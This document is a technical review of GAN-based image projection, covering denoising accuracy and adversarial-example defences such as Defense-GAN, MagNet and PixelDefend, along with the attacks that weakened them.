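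Because k is usually much smaller than n, the condition is approximately that the generator's typical error per pixel is smaller than the noise per pixel. The smaller the noise, the more accurate the generator must be. The range of a real generator isn't flat, so the limits are approximate, but the same trade-off applies.

It is harder for projection to beat another denoiser than to improve on the noisy image. If the other method leaves a tenth of the noise energy, projection beats it only when r² + σ²k/n is below σ²/10. In the MNIST-sized example, this lowers the largest allowable representation error from 2.76 to about 0.76 at pixel noise of 0.1, and from 0.55 to about 0.15 at 0.02.

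*Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder* (2020) points out that a GAN can produce attractive images and still have a large representation error for the particular image someone wants to recover, so looking at its output is not a reliable way to check whether it is accurate enough. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) traces such errors to codes of the wrong length, generators that have stopped producing some kinds of image, and gaps in the training data. CelebA contains relatively few people with beards, glasses or dark skin. In that paper, a DCGAN trained on CelebA was used to reconstruct a man's photograph from a limited number of measurements, and the result left out his glasses and beard. Such errors are a particular concern in medicine, where the unusual feature may be the one the doctor is looking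 for.

Asim and colleagues also tested denoising on 50 held-out real CelebA faces, at pixel noise levels from 0.01 to 0.2. They compared a DCGAN with k = 100 and n = 12,288 against Glow, an invertible network. Glow's code has as many numbers as the image, and every image has a code, so its representation error is zero. Glow did better than the DCGAN throughout, which they attribute to the DCGAN's representation error, but Glow also had about 19 times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause. With suitable settings, Glow beat BM3D by almost 2 dB at high noise and roughly matched it at low noise. A generative model can therefore outperform BM3D on real faces, but the model that did so here had no short code.

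### Digits and atoms

Heckel and colleagues measured both kinds of error on handwritten digits. Their generator was the second half of an autoencoder trained on MNIST. It is not a GAN, because it was trained without a discriminator, but the search for a code works the same way. They trained one version with k = 10 and another with k = 20, both with layers of 400 and 784 units, and used them to denoise test digits at noise energies σ² from 0 to 6. The highest noise energy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 per pixel.

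For both versions, the squared error rose roughly linearly with σ². This fits the flat-case formula, in which r² is the error at zero noise and k/n is the slope. The version with k = 10 had the larger error at zero noise because it couldn't represent the digits as well, but its error grew only about half as fast. (One passage in the paper gives k = 10 the steeper slope, but the graph's caption gives it to k = 20, as the formula does.) The shorter code is better once the noise is strong enough for its slower error growth to make up for the detail it loses. In the flat case, this happens when 10σ²/n exceeds the difference between the two squared representation errors.

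In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Electron Miscroscope Image Denoising*, Chen and Stanley, two students at New York University, applied the method to electron-microscope images of atoms. They trained GANs on random patches of 512 by 512 pixels from 3,000 simulated images. Their first GAN produced only empty background, and an improved version kept generating the same few images from different codes until they slowed the generator's learning and sped up the discriminator's. For each noisy image, they ran 1,500 search steps from each of ten random codes, then up to 10,000 more from the best of the ten.

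A GAN with k = 50 scored between 27.6 and 27.7 dB at every noise level except the most extreme one. Stanley and Chen (2020), in *Image Denoising with Generative Adversarial Networks*, a talk on the same project, add that the search found very similar images whatever the noise level. A large representation error would also produce this stability. With k = 50 and n = 262,144, projection leaves only 0.02% of the noise energy under the flat-case formula, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the generator.

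The denoised images support this explanation. They were sharp and looked realistic but had the wrong atomic structure, with more rows of slightly smaller atoms than the originals. Chen and Stanley had checked that the search could recover generated images almost perfectly, so they concluded that it was probably finding the closest image the GAN could produce, and that the GAN's output wasn't varied enough to include the right one. A score of 27.65 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the maximum brightness at each pixel. If the noise were weaker than that, the noisy image would be closer to the original than the denoised one.

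The GAN outscored a conventional denoiser at every noise level except the most extreme, but that denoiser was a weak baseline. Its developers had trained it for exactly that extreme level, with adjustments for real microscope images, and Chen and Stanley could not reproduce the 38.05 dB that the developers had reported there. GANs with k = 100 and k = 150 did worse than the one with k = 50, although a longer code should be able to represent more images. Chen and Stanley suspect that training covered the smaller space of codes more thoroughly.

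The remaining loss also depends on the kind of image. In an earlier check, Stanley and Chen searched their GANs' outputs for matches to clean images that the GANs had not generated, all greyscale and 32 by 32 pixels. The remaining loss was below 0.01 for a handwritten digit and about 25 for an everyday photograph. These were single examples, but a large gap is not surprising because photographs vary far more than digits.

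### Generators trained on noisy images

Chen and Stanley could train on clean images because they simulated them. Real electron-microscope images have no clean version, and a GAN trained on noisy images learns to reproduce the noise. Kaneko and Harada showed this in *Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, using CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 25 on the 0-to-255 scale). They measured Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. An ordinary GAN scored 145.8, while a version designed to learn clean images from the same noisy data scored 26.7.

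Their method adds a second generator that produces only noise. The discriminator compares the sum of a generated image and generated noise with real noisy images. To keep the generators' roles separate, the version that scored 26.7 restricts the second generator to Gaussian noise that is independent across pixels. Objects and edges don't have this form, so the first generator has to supply them.

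An ordinary GAN trained on noisy images would be a poor choice for projection. A short code still can't match most of the grain in a particular photograph, but if every image in the GAN's range is grainy, the nearest one will be too. Projection would then replace the original grain with different grain.

Kaneko and Harada used their generators differently, to produce pairs of clean and noisy images on which they trained a conventional denoiser. On photographs of bedrooms with the same strength of Gaussian noise, it reached 32.36 dB, compared with 31.41 dB for the colour version of BM3D and 32.90 dB for a denoiser trained on real clean images. The denoiser doesn't have to return an image from the generator's range, so the generator's representation error affects it only through the training examples.

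### Longer codes

A longer code can reduce the representation error, but it also lets the generator reproduce more of the noise. This trade-off has been studied mainly in StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. StyleGAN converts a code of 512 numbers into another 512 numbers, w, and supplies w to each of 18 layers. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, found that searching for either the code or w gave poor matches to real photographs. They therefore searched for a separate w for each layer, which gives 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, in an extended space called W+.

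The search could then reproduce a photograph of Barack Obama with only slight smoothing. It also produced reasonable copies of cats, dogs, paintings and cars, although the generator was trained only on human faces. This is useful for editing photographs, but the extended range is no longer restricted to faces. When Abdal and colleagues gave the search damaged portraits, such as one with the nose removed, it reproduced the damage instead of filling in the missing part. A denoiser needs to return a clean image when its input is corrupted.

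W+ would still remove nearly all random noise under the flat-case formula. An image of this size has more than three million pixel values, so 9,216 numbers would retain only about 0.3% of the noise energy, 18 times as much as a single w would. Some extensions search over many more values. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes a successor, Image2StyleGAN++, which also searches over StyleGAN's noise inputs to recover fine detail. Such a search can easily copy grain, because grain is also fine detail.

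Poirier-Ginter and Lalonde (2023), in *Robust Unsupervised StyleGAN Image Restoration*, tried to get the benefits of a long code without fitting the noise. Their search first adjusts a single w, then a separate w for each layer, and finally a separate w for each filter in each layer, for a total of millions of numbers. Each stage starts from the previous stage's result and takes only 150 steps, which get smaller from stage to stage. The final code could in principle reproduce much of the noise, but the search stops before the code has moved far from that of an ordinary face.

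The experimenters compared this method with DDRM, a denoiser based on a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. On faces with strong Gaussian noise, DDRM was more accurate. Its average distance from the clean image was 0.336, against 0.452 for StyleGAN, on a measure designed to reflect how people see differences. The StyleGAN images were more realistic, scoring 19.25 against 43.28 on a version of FID (lower is better), but a realistic face may still be the wrong face. When the experimenters cut off pixel values outside the valid range, so that the noise no longer fitted DDRM's assumptions, StyleGAN was also more accurate, with a distance of 0.450 against 0.530 for DDRM.

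Glow, with a code as long as the image, can reproduce any noisy image exactly, so projection alone removes nothing. Asim and colleagues instead minimised the distance plus a penalty on large codes:

$$\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + \gamma\|z\|_2^2$$

The penalty works because noisy images need larger codes than natural ones. At pixel noise of 0.2, a weight of γ = 0.05 gave the best results. At γ = 0.001 the network fitted the noise, and at γ = 1 it no longer matched the photograph well enough. The penalty thus keeps the network from fitting noise, as a short code does in an ordinary GAN, but its weight needs tuning.

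The same trade-off affects searches over a diffusion model's starting noise, which also has as many numbers as the image. Xia and colleagues tested one such search on enlarging small, noisy face images fourfold. It scored 26.73 dB at pixel noise of 0.05 and 15.95 dB at 0.20. Their own method, which weighs the fit to the image against how probable the starting noise is, scored 27.29 and 23.29 dB at the same noise levels.

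Stopping early can also be surprisingly effective on its own. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) used an early-stopped search to fill in missing pixels in face photographs and reached 33.78 dB. It still reached 32.62 dB with a diffusion model trained on pictures of churches. Such a model contains little information about faces, so much of the success must come from what natural images have in common and from how the search proceeds.

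### Comparison with current methods

In the most direct recent comparison, a diffusion model did much better than a GAN. Xia and colleagues ran their method on faces with pixel noise of 0.05, once with a diffusion model and once with a GAN, StyleGAN2. For fourfold enlargement, the diffusion model scored 27.29 dB and the GAN 18.27 dB. For filling in images with 92% of their pixels missing, the scores were 26.72 and 17.80 dB. A 9 dB gap means the GAN's squared error was about eight times as large. Both tasks involve missing information as well as noise, so the gap could be different for plain denoising. *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) attributes GANs' weaker performance on such problems to representation error.

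The best results on plain Gaussian noise come from networks trained specifically to remove it. In the 2026 competition, Paudel and colleagues gave entrants about 86,000 clean photographs for training and tested them on 200 others, with a noise standard deviation of 50 out of 255. The leading teams mostly used Transformers and Mamba networks, which can relate distant parts of an image, and the top four finished within 0.03 dB of one another. The winning score was 29.90 dB, which means the remaining error had less than 3% of the energy of the original noise.

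To match that score on the same photographs, a GAN's representation error alone would have to be below about 3% of the brightness range at each pixel. The GAN trained on simulated atoms did not reach that level, even though its images were much less varied than the competition's high-resolution photographs of many different subjects. Poirier-Ginter and Lalonde note that it is difficult even to train StyleGAN on a collection as varied as ImageNet.

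## The view that projection also removes adversarial perturbations

A GAN that loses too much detail to be a good denoiser might still protect a classifier, which only needs an image that clearly belongs to the right category. A smoother face or a plainer shirt may be enough. In 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed projecting every image onto the range of a generator before classifying it, or moving it closer to the training data in some other way. They expected this to remove adversarial perturbations for much the same reason that it removes random noise.

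### The case for projection

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) makes the argument most directly. A classifier is trained only on natural images, so its training does not determine how it behaves far from them. Natural images form a low-dimensional set, but small perturbations can reach a very high-dimensional region around it, which is much harder to learn. An attacker can search this region for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Projection returns the image to the set of natural images, where the classifier is reliable.

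If projection removes adversarial perturbations, it has large practical advantages as a defence. The defender trains the generator only on clean images, so they don't need to know which attack to expect. They can also add projection to a system already in use, without retraining the classifier.

The main alternative, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the classifier's training data and may protect only against the attacks it included. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on examples from the one-step gradient-sign attack. When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, the classifier was 91% accurate against that attack but at most 7% accurate against three stronger ones.

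*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) later proved part of the argument for a simple case. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and all its training images lie in a flat subspace. Each training step adds multiples of training images to a unit's weights, so it changes only the part of the weights that lies in that subspace. The perpendicular part keeps its random starting values. It has no effect on clean images, but it changes the score as soon as an image leaves the subspace.

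Suppose that ℓ of the n directions are perpendicular to the subspace and that a share q of the hidden units are on. With high probability, the slope of the score in the steepest perpendicular direction is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\ell}{2n}}$$

When the data has a lower dimension, ℓ is larger and this guaranteed slope is steeper. Melamed and colleagues also construct a small perpendicular perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and the same direction changes the answer for many images. Projection onto the subspace would remove this perturbation completely.

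The construction requires many more perpendicular directions than hidden units. For a 784-pixel image, this condition allows at most three hidden units, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but does not cover practical classifiers. As another remedy, Melamed and colleagues found that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust in the perpendicular directions.

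Other theoretical work supports this view. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes much of adversarial vulnerability to the number of directions that lead off the data manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that for two-layer networks, a larger gap between the dimensions of the data and the image space makes off-manifold attacks easier without reducing accuracy on ordinary data. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) questions whether this is the whole explanation, because approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones in its experiments.

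### Whether perturbed images leave the data

Song and colleagues tested the second step of the argument with a PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN is a generative model that calculates the probability of an image by estimating the probability of each pixel value given the earlier ones, then multiplying these probabilities together. Attacked images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable under the model than clean ones, although people could barely see the changes.

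Random noise also made images much less probable. Song and colleagues set a threshold that 175 of 10,000 clean test images failed. After they added random changes of up to 8 out of 255, 9,874 images failed it, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. Moving an image away from the data distribution therefore does not by itself cause misclassification.

They reply that robustness to random noise comes from the classifier's design, and that the training data don't guarantee it. They describe a classifier that gives its normal answer for probable images and guesses at random for improbable ones. By their calculation, it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. This shows that a classifier can perform well on clean data and very badly just outside it. It doesn't explain why real classifiers withstand most changes that move an image off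 the data but fail on a chosen few, or establish that projection removes the harmful part of a perturbation.

### How Defense-GAN works

Defense-GAN, the method of Samangouei and colleagues, uses nearly the same search as the denoiser of Tripathi and colleagues. Its generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x} D(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z} D(G(z))$$

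If D's score can't change too steeply between similar images, the largest achievable difference between its average scores for real and generated images measures the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. Samangouei and colleagues chose this variant because it trains more stably than the original GAN.

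For each image x, Defense-GAN runs L gradient steps from each of R random codes, keeps the code z* whose generated image G(z*) is closest to x, and gives that image to the classifier in place of x.

The main experiments used L = 200 and R = 10, which took about 0.7 seconds per image on one graphics card. The classifier can train on the original images or on their projections. In theory the choice should hardly matter, because a good generator reproduces clean images almost exactly.

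### What the formal motivation establishes

Samangouei and colleagues support that last claim with a theorem from Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*. Under ideal training, the theorem states, the average representation error shrinks to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2\Big] \to 0$$

where G_t is the generator after t training steps. The proof starts from the result of Goodfellow and colleagues that, under ideal training, the density of generated images converges to the density of real ones. Wherever the generated density is positive, some code produces the image exactly, so the error there is zero. The remaining images make up a vanishing share of the data, and because pixel values are bounded, they contribute almost nothing to the average.

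The theorem assumes the same ideal training conditions as Goodfellow and colleagues' result, and Kabkab and colleagues acknowledge that these may be too strict in practice. A more basic problem is that the theorem also requires the real images to have a continuous density, so they must fill some volume of the n-dimensional space. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that a generator whose code is shorter than the image has a range with no volume, so it can't match such a density.

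The assumption also conflicts with the reason for expecting the defence to work. If natural images lie on a thin manifold, they have no density in the full space and the theorem does not apply. If they fill a volume, and the generator fills it too, the theorem can guarantee perfect recovery of clean images. But the generator can then also produce slightly perturbed copies of a clean image inside that volume, and projection would leave those copies unchanged. A generator may still come close to a thin manifold in practice, but experiments have to show this.

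No theorem shows that projection removes adversarial perturbations. Samangouei and colleagues write only that "we hypothesize that this step will help reduce the adversarial noise", because that noise has a different distribution from the training images. A different distribution does not guarantee removal, since even random noise can remain after projection if it lies along the generator's range, as a uniform brightening may. The case for Defense-GAN therefore depends on its test results.

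### The original results

Samangouei and colleagues tested several classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They also tested gender classification on CelebA faces, with only two restarts. The attacks included the gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for a small perturbation that fools the classifier. The table gives the accuracy of classifier A in their white-box tests.

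| Images and attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Defense-GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient-sign | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 65.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.7% | 14.1% | 98.9% | 7.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient-sign | 93.4% | 10.2% | 87.9% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, gradient-sign | 96.5% | 8.7% | 92.6% | 12.3% |
| CelebA, Carlini–Wagner | 96.5% | 4.6% | 82.1% | 56.9% |

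These are striking recoveries, especially since Defense-GAN never trained on an attacked image, while the adversarial training used gradient-sign examples.

In the black-box tests, the attacker computed gradient-sign perturbations on a substitute classifier trained on 150 real images and on synthetic ones labelled by the target. For another classifier, F, with L = 400 and R = 10, Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.6% at ε = 0.1 to 93.1% at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 88.4% to 51.3%. Samangouei and colleagues note that people also find the clothing hard to recognise at ε = 0.3, so part of this drop occurs because the perturbation obscures the clothing.

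The black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than the white-box ones, which should not happen, because an attacker who knows the whole system can also run the black-box attacks. Classifier A with Defense-GAN scored 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST under the white-box gradient-sign attack, but only 58.6% or 47.9%, depending on the substitute model, under black-box attacks with the same ε, L and R. On MNIST the white-box figure was 98.8% and the lower black-box figure was 91.4%. The true white-box accuracy therefore can't be above about 48% on Fashion-MNIST or 91% on MNIST.

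The white-box accuracy was probably high because the attacks were weak. A gradient attack on the whole system requires computing how a small change in the image affects all L search steps, which is difficult because each step depends on the one before. Samangouei and colleagues count this difficulty as an advantage of the defence, but it may mean that the high accuracy reflects only gradient masking.

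### Search steps and restarts

Longer searches improved accuracy on clean images but eventually brought back some of the perturbation. The following figures are for MNIST, with classifier F trained on projections, ten restarts, and a black-box attack at ε = 0.3.

| Search steps L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
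| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Samangouei and colleagues say the final drop occurs because a long search retains some of the adversarial noise. The pattern was less clear on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under attack was highest, 55.2%, at 800 steps, and the drop to 53.4% at 1,600 steps was within the variation between runs.

The MNIST result is small, but it doesn't fit the argument well. If the range were flat, a perturbation perpendicular to it would not affect the search, because it would add the same amount to every candidate's squared distance. A longer search could not bring the perturbation back. A real range is curved, so the comparison is inexact, but the drop suggests that the generator could reproduce part of the perturbation and that the shorter searches stopped before doing so.

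The number of restarts mattered even more. With 100 steps from a single starting code, accuracy on MNIST was 70.4% for clean images and 53.3% for attacked ones. With 20 restarts, it rose to 99.7% and 94.6%, so a single search evidently often stopped at a poor match. Samangouei and colleagues concede that the number of steps (L) and restarts (R) may be hard to choose without knowing the attack, which weakens the claim that the defence works without that knowledge.

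### Detection by reconstruction error

The search also measures how far an image is from the generator's range. If perturbed images lie farther away than clean ones, the defender can reject suspicious images instead of trying to repair them. Samangouei and colleagues propose a simple test, which flags an image as attacked if

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

A lower threshold θ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images.

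They tried this on gradient-sign attacks and found that it worked well when L and R were large, but that small perturbations were hard to detect without many false alarms. Perturbation size helps explain this. On MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a squared length of about 71, while 0.1 gives about 8. A perturbation that leads away from the range increases the image's squared distance from it by roughly the perturbation's squared length. The defender can detect this increase only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation in distance among clean images, some of which the generator reproduces much better than others. A poor search increases this variation, so restarts also help detection.

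The test can't detect a perturbation that lies along the range. A white-box attacker who knows θ can also look for a perturbation that fools the classifier and stays below θ.

### Invert-and-Classify and untrained networks

Ilyas and colleagues independently developed almost the same defence, called Invert-and-Classify. It also searches for the nearest generated image, and it rejects the input if that image is too far away. For CelebA they used a GAN with k = 128 and n = 12,288. For MNIST they used the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which turns 20 numbers into an image of a digit.

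They tested gender classification on CelebA, with pixel values from −1 to 1. Without an attack, projection lowered accuracy from 97% to 84%, a large loss caused by representation error. Projection raised accuracy from 1% to 82% under the gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.05, and from 0% to 73% with ε = 0.2. Accuracy rose from 0% to between 65% and 77% under three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The lower end of that range is a weak result, since guessing between two categories is right about half the time.

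These attacks targeted the unprotected classifier, so they tested whether projection removes perturbations that were made without taking projection into account. Ilyas and colleagues also considered attacks on the whole system. They could not get an attack to work through the search, which typically took more than 2,000 steps. They then trained one substitute network to imitate the protected classifier and another to imitate only the projection, but perturbations made with these substitutes mostly failed against the real system. They also found pairs of similar generated faces that the classifier labelled differently, a problem that projection can't solve.

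ImageNet was too varied for them to expect a good generator, so they proposed a version that needs no training data. It uses the deep image prior, an untrained network with random weights. The search keeps the code z fixed and adjusts the network's weights φ until its output resembles the image:

$$\min_\phi \|x - G_\phi(z)\|_2$$

Given enough steps, such a network can reproduce an image very accurately, including any perturbation. The defence therefore depends on stopping after the output resembles the photograph but before it reproduces the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues tested it against a multi-step version of the gradient-sign attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

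| ε (pixels from −1 to 1) | Most steps allowed | Clean, with defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 52% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 35% | 1% | 30% |

The unprotected classifier was 71% accurate on clean photographs, and accuracy with the defence was 19 to 36 points lower. Ilyas and colleagues also chose the number of steps to suit the strength of the attack, which a real defender would not know in advance.

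One setting could not work for all three attacks because the search stopped if the average squared pixel error fell below 0.005, whatever the attack's strength. An attack that moves every pixel by 0.05 produces an average squared error of only 0.0025, so the search could stop before it had to match any of the perturbation. At ε = 0.10 the error is 0.01, so even a perfect copy of the clean photograph would not meet the stopping rule, and the search could meet it only by copying part of the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues found that more than 100 steps did restore the perturbation at this strength, and that the result still fooled the classifier.

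### MagNet, PixelDefend and Cowboy

Other defences also tried to return images to the training data, but by different methods. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaced the search with an autoencoder trained to reproduce clean images. Meng and Chen expected it to turn a slightly perturbed image into a similar normal one in a single pass. For images too far from the data to repair, they added detectors that reject images the autoencoder reproduces badly. On CIFAR-10, they also used detectors that reject an image if passing it through the autoencoder changes the classifier's output too much.

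Accuracy rose from 0% to 99.5% on MNIST and from 0% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10 against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack made without knowledge of the defence. These figures count a rejected attack as a correct answer, so they can't be compared directly with Defense-GAN's accuracy. This is also why the CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 86.8% the protected classifier achieved on clean images.

Meng and Chen trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder to remove weak Gaussian noise. It had no narrow middle layer to restrict its output, so its success can't be due to projection onto a low-dimensional range.

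When Meng and Chen removed the detectors and computed the attack through the autoencoder, accuracy fell to about zero. They argued that no defence was likely to withstand a white-box attacker and proposed choosing one of eight autoencoders at random for each test. An attack designed for one autoencoder then succeeded only about a fifth of the time, though an attacker could also look for a perturbation that works on all eight. They warned that their good results might mean only that existing attacks were too weak. Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that the defence could be broken.

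PixelDefend makes an image more probable instead of looking for the nearest generated one. It goes through the image value by value and replaces each with the most probable value under the PixelCNN, within a fixed distance of the original. Song and colleagues set this distance to 16 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The limit is necessary because an unrestricted search would turn every photograph into the same, most probable picture. It also keeps more detail than projection onto a short code, although accuracy on clean images still fell from 92% to 85%.

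For attacks of up to 8 out of 255, PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. An adjusted version combined with adversarial training reached 70%, compared with 32% for the best adversarially trained classifier without PixelDefend. But Song and colleagues chose the adjusted version's threshold with knowledge of the possible attacks. The attacks also targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system, failed, and invited others to try. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with PixelDefend to 9%.

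Cowboy, which Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, proposed, keeps Defense-GAN's search but also uses the discriminator. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 - \log D(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the result close to the input, and the second favours generated images that the discriminator D scores as real. A larger σ gives the second term more weight. If training were perfect, D would score every generated image ½ and the second term would have no effect, so this term can help only by steering the search away from the generator's mistakes.

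Santhanam and Grnarova report that the discriminator generally scored attacked images lower than clean ones, for five attacks on four image collections, and they take this as evidence that attacked images lie off the data manifold. A low score is therefore a reason to suspect an image. They also found, in a simple two-dimensional example, that a discriminator can give high scores to regions that contain no data, so a high score does not show that an image is safe.

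In their tests, Cowboy usually beat Defense-GAN by a few points, but both were far less reliable than the original Defense-GAN results suggested. On MNIST, under a multi-step attack called projected gradient descent, Cowboy raised accuracy from 2% to 81% and Defense-GAN raised it to 74%. Under the basic iterative method, a closely related attack, accuracy reached only 15% with Cowboy and 12% with Defense-GAN. On Fashion-MNIST, cleaning images after a fifth, weaker attack lowered accuracy from 50% to 34% with Cowboy and 32% with Defense-GAN.

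## The objection that the generator can itself produce adversarial images

Projection removes random noise because very little of the noise points along the generator's range. An attacker, however, can choose a perturbation that stays within that range. The generator can produce the resulting image, so projection leaves it unchanged. If the classifier mislabels the image before projection, it will still mislabel it afterward.

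This objection applies even to a perfect search. Whether the imperfect search in Defense-GAN gives some protection of its own is a separate question.

### Perturbations along the range

The flat case shows the difference most clearly. If the clean image x₀ lies in a k-dimensional subspace and the attacker picks a perturbation e in the same subspace, then

$$P(x_0+e) = x_0 + e$$

and the perturbation keeps its full length. With n = 784 and k = 20, random noise keeps only about 16% of its length on average, so the chosen change keeps about 6.3 times as much as noise of equal size.

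The effect on the classifier matters more than the length. Suppose again that the classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x. The score after projection is

$$w\cdot P(x_0+e) = w\cdot x_0 + (Pw)\cdot e$$

so the protected system is just another linear classifier, with weights Pw in place of w. An attacker who can make a change of length ρ points it along Pw and moves the score by ρ‖Pw‖. Random noise of the same length typically moves it by only ρ‖Pw‖/√n. The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore √n, or 28 for an MNIST digit, which is exactly what it was without projection.

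Projection does weaken the attack if Pw is much shorter than w. If the subspace were unrelated to the classifier, Pw would typically be about √(k/n) times as long as w, and the attacker would need a perturbation 6.3 times as large. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard found the same factor for an attacker confined to randomly chosen directions. But a generator's directions are the ways in which digits vary, such as slant, thickness, or the gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9. A classifier has to respond to some of these directions to tell digits apart, so we can't expect projection to remove most of w.

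The range of a real generator is curved, but it is nearly flat close to any given image. A small change to the code moves the image along a combination of at most k directions, and a white-box attacker can compute those directions from the generator.

### The worst-case bound

For a curved range, the triangle inequality limits how far a perturbation can move the output. Let x = x₀ + e be the perturbed image and x̂ the nearest image in the range. If x₀ is in the range, x̂ is at least as close to x as x₀ is, so its distance from x is at most ‖e‖. Going from x̂ to x and then from x to x₀ gives

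$$\|\hat{x}-x_0\|_2 \le \|\hat{x}-x\|_2 + \|x-x_0\|_2 \le 2\|e\|_2$$

This holds for any range and any perturbation, but it contains no factor of k/n. A shorter code does not improve it.

Projection onto a curved range can nearly double the length of a perturbation, so the factor of 2 is not just slack in the proof. Suppose the range is a circle and the attacker pushes a point on it inwards, to just beyond the centre. The nearest point on the circle is now opposite the starting point, and its distance from the starting point is almost twice the length of the push. Projection onto a flat range never lengthens a perturbation.

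If x₀ lies outside the range, with representation error r, the same steps give a limit of r + 2‖e‖.

Bora and colleagues proved a bound of this worst-case kind for reconstruction from a small number of random measurements. With high probability over the choice of measurements,

$$\|G(\hat{z})-x_0\|_2 \le 6r + 3\|e\|_2 + 2\tau$$

where e is now the error in the measurements and τ is how far the search falls short of the best fit. Their underlying lemma also covers ordinary denoising, where the measurements are simply the pixel values. The noise term then becomes 2‖e‖, the same as in the triangle inequality.

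For random noise, Heckel and colleagues obtained a squared error of about σ²k/n, up to factors that depend on the network. In the flat case with n = 784 and k = 20, this gives an error of about 0.16σ, compared with 3σ from the noise term of Bora and colleagues. The 0.16σ figure requires noise that is independent of the generator, so only the 3σ figure is relevant to a white-box attack.

Ilyas and colleagues used a similar inequality to look for attacks. Their defence rejects any image more than η from its projection. If a clean image and a perturbed copy at distance ε both pass this test, their projections are at most 2η + ε apart. In the 2019 version of their paper, they therefore searched for two codes whose images were within that distance but for which the classifier gave very different outputs. They called this the overpowered attack because it lets the attacker choose both images and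 decide where the defence's search for a projection ends up. It reduced the accuracy of Invert-and-Classify to 0%.

The pair of images need not be close to any real photograph, so finding such a pair does not necessarily produce an attack on a particular photograph. The inequality is more useful for showing that, if no such pair existed, no perturbation of size ε could change the classifier's answer without being rejected. Projection therefore reduces the set of images on which the classifier has to be robust from the whole n-dimensional space to the generator's range, but the classifier still has to be robust there.

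### Adversarial digits in the range

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested how robust a classifier is on that smaller set in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They assumed that Defense-GAN could project perfectly and looked for adversarial digits that the generator could produce. For each clean MNIST digit x they minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

over the code z. The first term keeps the generated image close to the clean digit. The second, ℓ, is low when the classifier gets the generated image wrong, and c sets how much weight it has. They started from the code that best matched the clean digit and took 50,000 gradient steps, which required less than a minute per image.

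The gradient is easy to compute because it passes through the generator only once. A perfect search would return G(z), so the attack need not backpropagate through the hundreds of search steps that made Defense-GAN hard to attack.

The attack succeeded on every digit, but the search had no fixed limit on the size of the change, and an attacker without a limit can always turn one digit into another. The size of the changes is therefore more informative than the success rate. Fooling the unprotected classifier, which was 99.3% accurate on clean digits, took a mean distortion of 0.0019, while fooling it with an image from the generator's range took 0.0027.

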